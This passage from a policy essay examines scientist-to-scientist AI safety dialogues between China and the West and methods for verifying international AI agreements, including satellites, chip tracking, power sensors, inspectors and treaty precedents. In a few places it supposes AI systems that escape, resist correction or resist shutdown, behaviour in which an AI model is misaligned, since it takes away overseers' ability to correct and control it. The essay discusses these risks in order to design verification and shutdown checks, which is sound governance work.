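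Another objection is that Chinese experts may speak only with official approval. University presidents in China are generally party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, and research priorities follow national ones. A Financial Times report on the Beijing meeting, reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, described the presence of Chinese officials as "tacit official endorsement". If so, a Chinese signature is poor evidence of what an expert privately believes but fairly good evidence of what Beijing will tolerate, which matters more to a negotiator. The Chinese signatories' acceptance of international audits also suggests that they were not simply repeating policy. Bengio and Russell's independence is not in doubt, but they cannot speak for Washington or Brussels.

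A harder objection to answer is that people agree easily when nobody is bound. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Beijing red lines, and two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the voluntary safety commitments made in Seoul. But ByteDance did not join, although a research head there had signed the same red lines. CAICT helped to release revised safety commitments for Chinese companies in July 2025, days after two of its staff had signed the Shanghai statement. These commitments mention "frontier fields" without defining the risks. The text was probably finished before the scientists met, so the omission is only modest evidence that signatures change little.

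Defenders of unofficial talks can point to the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. These conferences were open to the same objections, since the participants were largely self-selected, the Soviet scientists came with Moscow's approval, and nothing they agreed was binding. Yet in September 1962, at a Pugwash meeting in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President John F. Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. The scientists' proposal likely influenced the offer, because the idea was unusual and the offer followed so soon. Moscow's approval of its scientists probably helped, because it gave them a way to reach the leadership.

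Pugwash also shows the limits of such influence. The two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests. The scientists had supplied a technical idea, but the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout did more to persuade the governments to sign. Governments also owned the nuclear weapons, and many of the scientists had worked on them. But private companies build most frontier AI, so a professor who persuades a minister has still not persuaded the companies that decide when to release a model.

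### What would settle the question

Dated drafts would be the best evidence of influence. The claim would be much stronger if an early draft of the Lima statement contained a sentence from the Brookings and Tsinghua talks, or if a former official described using such a sentence. Historians of Pugwash had to wait decades for some material of this kind.

For now, distinctive ideas are better evidence of IDAIS's influence than common phrases. A Chinese regulation that mentioned human control would be weak evidence, because Chinese drafters were using those words before IDAIS began. A compulsory Chinese standard would be stronger evidence if it set thresholds for a model's capabilities and required independent experts to approve the developer's safety case once the model passed them. The Venice scientists proposed that combination, and China has no equivalent.

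The rights-first side needs a test of its own. The organisers of the next IDAIS meeting could invite an official from the European AI Office and a human rights lawyer to take part from the first day, and propose adding one sentence stating that nothing in the statement limits existing human rights obligations. If Fu and Xue signed, European negotiators would have wording to propose to Beijing. If they asked for a sentence on non-interference in exchange, learning whether the Europeans could accept it would be just as useful.

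## Can promises be checked without interference?

The scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 wanted red lines that others could verify. Companies would keep or break promises to respect those lines mostly inside their own data centres, where foreigners cannot see. If Beijing cannot check what American developers do, it may give an American promise little weight, and Washington would reason the same way about China. But checking means looking inside another state, which sovereignty-first governments readily call interference.

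Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four questions. Did the developer's chips do the work it declared? Does the resulting model have the properties the rules require, such as a pass on an agreed test? Did the same data centre do anything else? Does anyone have an undeclared data centre? A rule on loss of control needs answers to all four, because it is little use knowing that one model shuts down on command if another, in an undeclared data centre, does not.

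### Seven kinds of check

The table lists the main options, starting with the least intrusive.

| Method | What it could reveal about loss of control | Secrets at risk | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|---|
| National reports | Which tests and shutdown procedures a government says its developers use | Few, since the government chooses what to include | Almost nobody, though rights-first states would want publication |
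| Incident notices | That a system has escaped or resisted correction | Security weaknesses | Companies, and both Washington and Beijing if notices had a deadline |
| Shared test methods | Whether both sides test for the same behaviour | Techniques that also improve models | Security agencies in both blocs |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large undeclared data centres, but not how a model behaves | Location and size of facilities | Sovereignty-first states, if asked for electricity records |
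| Declared chip inventories | How much training a country could do, and where | Total computing power, perhaps including military sites | China, while it faces export controls, and American security agencies |
| Devices on chips or in data centres | Whether the chips did the declared work | Code, training data and model weights | China, the United States and companies, plus rights groups if the devices record users |
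| Inspectors | Whether sites, chips and shutdown controls match the declaration | Anything the inspectors see | Sovereignty-first states on principle, and the United States in practice |

### Reports, notices and shared tests

A national report is only as reliable as the domestic checks behind it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a Californian law under which frontier companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can verify their claims. A government with such a law could send foreign counterparts findings it had checked, whereas without one it could only forward what companies told it.

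Incident notices could be more informative than annual reports, but when a government sends none, outsiders cannot tell whether an incident has occurred. Many governments are also badly prepared to send notices. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries and finds that only about a quarter have relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30 percent have such arrangements for warning other countries.

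Chinese researchers wrote most of the report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, with contributions from Alibaba, Huawei and the state academy CAICT. They warn that outsiders cannot easily tell from company statements alone whether safeguards are in place. They propose three levels of checks: reviewing commitments, testing how models behave and technical verification. The report shows that organisations close to the Chinese government can discuss verification openly, though it does not represent the government's position.

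Shared tests need claims that someone can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into such claims. An example would be "This model stopped within ten seconds in all 1,000 trials", because another laboratory could repeat the trials.

Even a specific result would be weaker evidence than arms inspectors are used to. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They could do so by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts would generally accept.

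### What satellites and chip records can show

States can use satellites to check each other's promises without needing permission. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check compliance with their arms treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be before methods like this stop working.

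Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on an ordinary building. In one test, software that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a government deliberately hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that as many as 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected.

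Chip records could narrow the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because few factories can make them.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a server and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server that sent the message. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

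The political difficulty would be greater. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where chips are, who uses them and for what, all of which they think are possible within about a year. These checks are mainly meant to enforce American export controls, although they add that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. China is unlikely to welcome this double use. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, after American legislators had called for location tracking. Beijing would be more likely to accept a register that covered American and Chinese chips equally and that Washington could not use to enforce its export controls.

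### Devices inside the data centre

A verifier needs some access to a data centre to learn what its chips are doing. Features built into a chip can log its activity. Network taps can record the data that passes between chips, and external sensors can measure electricity use. Ideally, the devices would confirm that the work matched the declaration without showing the verifier any code or data.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an external sensor on a single Nvidia chip. The sensor recorded the electric current during permitted work, and software then flagged any later readings that looked different. The system detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator had secretly tampered with the first recording, the system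 could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The experiment also used a very small model, so it does not show that the method would work on a frontier cluster.

Neither government would trust a processor that the other supplied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic that avoids this problem, though it does not address hidden chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues propose combining purpose-built monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified and can use to analyse confidential records. They think checks on data centres are possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

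None of this is ready for a treaty. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Baker and colleagues expect that rivals will be able to get around both on-chip and external devices until engineers make substantial progress. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete system on thousands of chips against a government determined to cheat.

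Engineers have begun to test parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which reruns a rack's declared work to check whether the results match. It also describes a testbed at Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both its failures and its successes. Because Amodo would profit from a market for verification, the published failures will be more informative than the company's optimism.

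Governments can partly make up for immature verification technology by admitting more foreign inspectors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think many agreements could probably be verified even very soon, but only with strong political will and some help from the countries being monitored. In the introductory *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, suggests that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better devices would allow the data centres to reopen and reduce the number of foreign inspectors a government had to admit, so research on verification could make an agreement easier for sovereignty-first states to accept.

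Rights-first states would instead worry that a device that records everything a data centre does could also record what people ask a chatbot. Baker and colleagues reduce this danger by covering only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and by keeping the records confidential. Negotiators could go further and exclude data centres that serve the public, but a developer might then hide training there.

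### Checking a limit on one training run

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations, to train a model. An American company declares a run on 20,000 H100 chips lasting 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the company gets 40 percent of that in practice, the run will use 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within the limit.

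Chinese verifiers could check the declaration in four steps:

1. Satellite images show a site with the cooling equipment expected for about 20 megawatts. This confirms that the site exists and its rough size.
2. Inspectors count the racks and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the company's list.
3. Power sensors show that the chips ran for 100 days. They do not settle the total, because at 60 percent efficiency the same chips would have performed about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations and broken the limit.
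4. During training, the company regularly saves the model's weights and gives the verifiers a digital fingerprint of each copy. The verifiers choose short segments at random, rerun them on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and see whether the results match.

The last step requires repeating only a random sample of the run's segments. If the company had falsified 5 percent of them, a check of 60 would catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. However, the secured cluster would need the company's code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Ansari classifies this method as still needing research.

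A company could also pass every check and then continue the training at a hidden site. With 5,000 chips, too few for satellites to detect reliably, it would need about six months to perform the remaining 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That might give a whistleblower or an intelligence agency enough time to notice.

A lower limit would be harder to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training. Koopmanschap and Barten list its limit as 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, 5,000 hidden chips would exceed that in six days. Governments would have to lower the limit over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

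It may be easier to check that a data centre does no training at all and runs only approved models. Lui (2026) accepts in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that this could support a pause, but warns against relying on it alone because checks on training itself would let some training continue.

Even a perfect check would show only the size of the run, which does not reliably indicate whether a model would resist shutdown. To learn whether the model can be controlled, the verifiers would also have to confirm that the company ran the agreed shutdown tests on this particular model. They could use the same fingerprints to make sure nobody had substituted a safer one.

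### Why states admitted chemical and nuclear inspectors

Sovereignty-first states have accepted foreign inspectors before. China, Russia, India and Iran all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Members declare any chemical weapons and certain chemical plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the declared sites. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The host cannot refuse, but it may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or by limiting inspectors to a set number of rooms of their choice.

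Several features of the Chemical Weapons Convention made its inspections easier to accept. Every member gives up the same weapons, so inspections do not protect anyone's lead. Countries that stay out cannot buy some chemicals from members. China had a further reason to join, because the convention requires Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. An AI agreement would need similar incentives, such as the access to technology that China already asks for.

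No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, probably because a request amounts to an accusation. Routine visits cause less offence, so they would be a better starting point for AI than a right to search a suspected laboratory.

The nuclear precedent is less encouraging. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, including China and the United States, have no such duty. They have volunteered lists of civilian sites from which the agency may choose which to inspect. In AI, the United States and China resemble the nuclear powers, since they have most of what needs inspecting and the most influence over the rules.

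Nuclear safeguards also show how inspectors can respect secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see its uranium centrifuges in full, saying it wanted to protect its technology. The two sides agreed on partial access that still let the agency account for the uranium. AI inspectors might similarly check a cluster's records and power use without examining the model. But software is harder to account for than uranium, because someone can copy a model's weights without leaving anything missing.

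### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Negotiators later spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and commercial secrets. The United States, a democracy, therefore did the most to stop inspections, although other governments also had reservations.

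Biology is hard to inspect because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small sample of a germ can be grown into a large one. AI has both problems, since the code that trains a useful agent can also train a dangerous one, and one copy of a model can become thousands. But training a frontier model still takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it more like producing nuclear material. Inspection is therefore most promising before and during a large training run, and much less promising once the weights have spread.

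In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The United States may therefore be softening its objection to biological inspections, though a speech does not commit it to admitting foreign inspectors to American laboratories.

### Sovereignty and rights in two recent treaties

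The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The agreement explicitly gives the WHO's secretariat no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies, or to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates. China supported the agreement. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia and Iran but also Poland and Italy. Italy cited concern for its national sovereignty.

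A similar clause could reassure governments that an AI body would not write their laws, but it would not get inspectors into laboratories. In July 2021 China rejected a WHO plan for further study of the origins of covid-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China would probably also resist a request to visit one of its AI laboratories after an accident, unless it had agreed to such visits beforehand.

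The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, protects both sovereignty and human rights. Article 5 requires members to respect sovereign equality and non-intervention, and gives no state the right to exercise jurisdiction on another's territory. Article 6 requires them to apply the convention consistently with human rights law and does not permit the suppression of rights such as free expression. Iran tried to have the sentence on suppression deleted, but lost the vote 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions.

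Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other rights groups still opposed the convention. It requires governments to help one another collect electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime did not involve a computer. Many of the safeguards depend on domestic law. A government that imprisons people for insulting its leader could therefore ask another country for a critic's messages. The other country may refuse if it believes the request is meant to punish political opinions, but the convention does not require it to.

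The EU, China and Russia signed the convention in October 2025, but the United States did not. Both blocs can evidently accept a treaty that protects both sovereignty and rights. But the rights groups' objection shows that a general clause on rights cannot make up for a duty that is dangerous in itself. That is another reason to limit the text of an AI agreement to models and developers.

### Consent and its political price

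Consent removes the legal objection to inspection, as it does for any other treaty duty. The IAEA also works with its members' consent, as Ansari notes, but it cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Some proposed AI chips would stop working unless a foreign authority kept renewing their licence. Many governments would reject such chips even if they accepted inspectors, because the chips would give outsiders power over their economies as well as information about them.

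Rights-first states and the United States also resist intrusive inspections. In the 1960s West Germany feared that nuclear inspectors would steal its industrial secrets, and European governments kept their own regional inspectorate alongside the IAEA. The United States belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The United States could hardly call these exceptions unreasonable if China claimed them for AI.

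The choice of inspector can make consent easier. AMC (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, compared past arms-control agreements and found that states most often inspect one another, though some agreements create a new inspectorate or use an existing organisation. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) recommends starting with bilateral arrangements for governments to oversee laboratories, while preparing an international inspectorate for the longer term. Starting bilaterally would suit Washington and Beijing, but not the countries left out of their talks.

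### A trial inspection

The most direct way to find out whether inspection is possible would be to try it by mutual consent, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it because it doubted it could measure Soviet tests accurately. In 1988 each side brought instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The treaty came into force two years later, with new verification rules.

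An AI version could be much less sensitive than a nuclear test. Each country would provide about 1,000 older chips, disconnected from the internet and loaded only with a public model and public data. The host would run 20 short training jobs and secretly break the declared limit in ten of them. Visitors would try to identify those ten using the agreed sensors and reruns. They would also order the host to shut down an AI agent and check that every copy had stopped. Both sides would then publish the number of violations caught, the number of false alarms and what the visitors had learned that they should not have. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) suggest that American national laboratories, including a monitoring centre at Sandia, help with technical dialogues. Such a centre could prepare the trial. European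 observers could confirm that the equipment recorded nothing about private users.

If the visitors missed most of the violations, the technology would not be ready. If they caught nearly all of them without learning any secrets, the two governments could repeat the trial on a larger cluster, where success would be harder. If either government refused to open even a room of old chips that held no secrets, it would be objecting to inspection itself.
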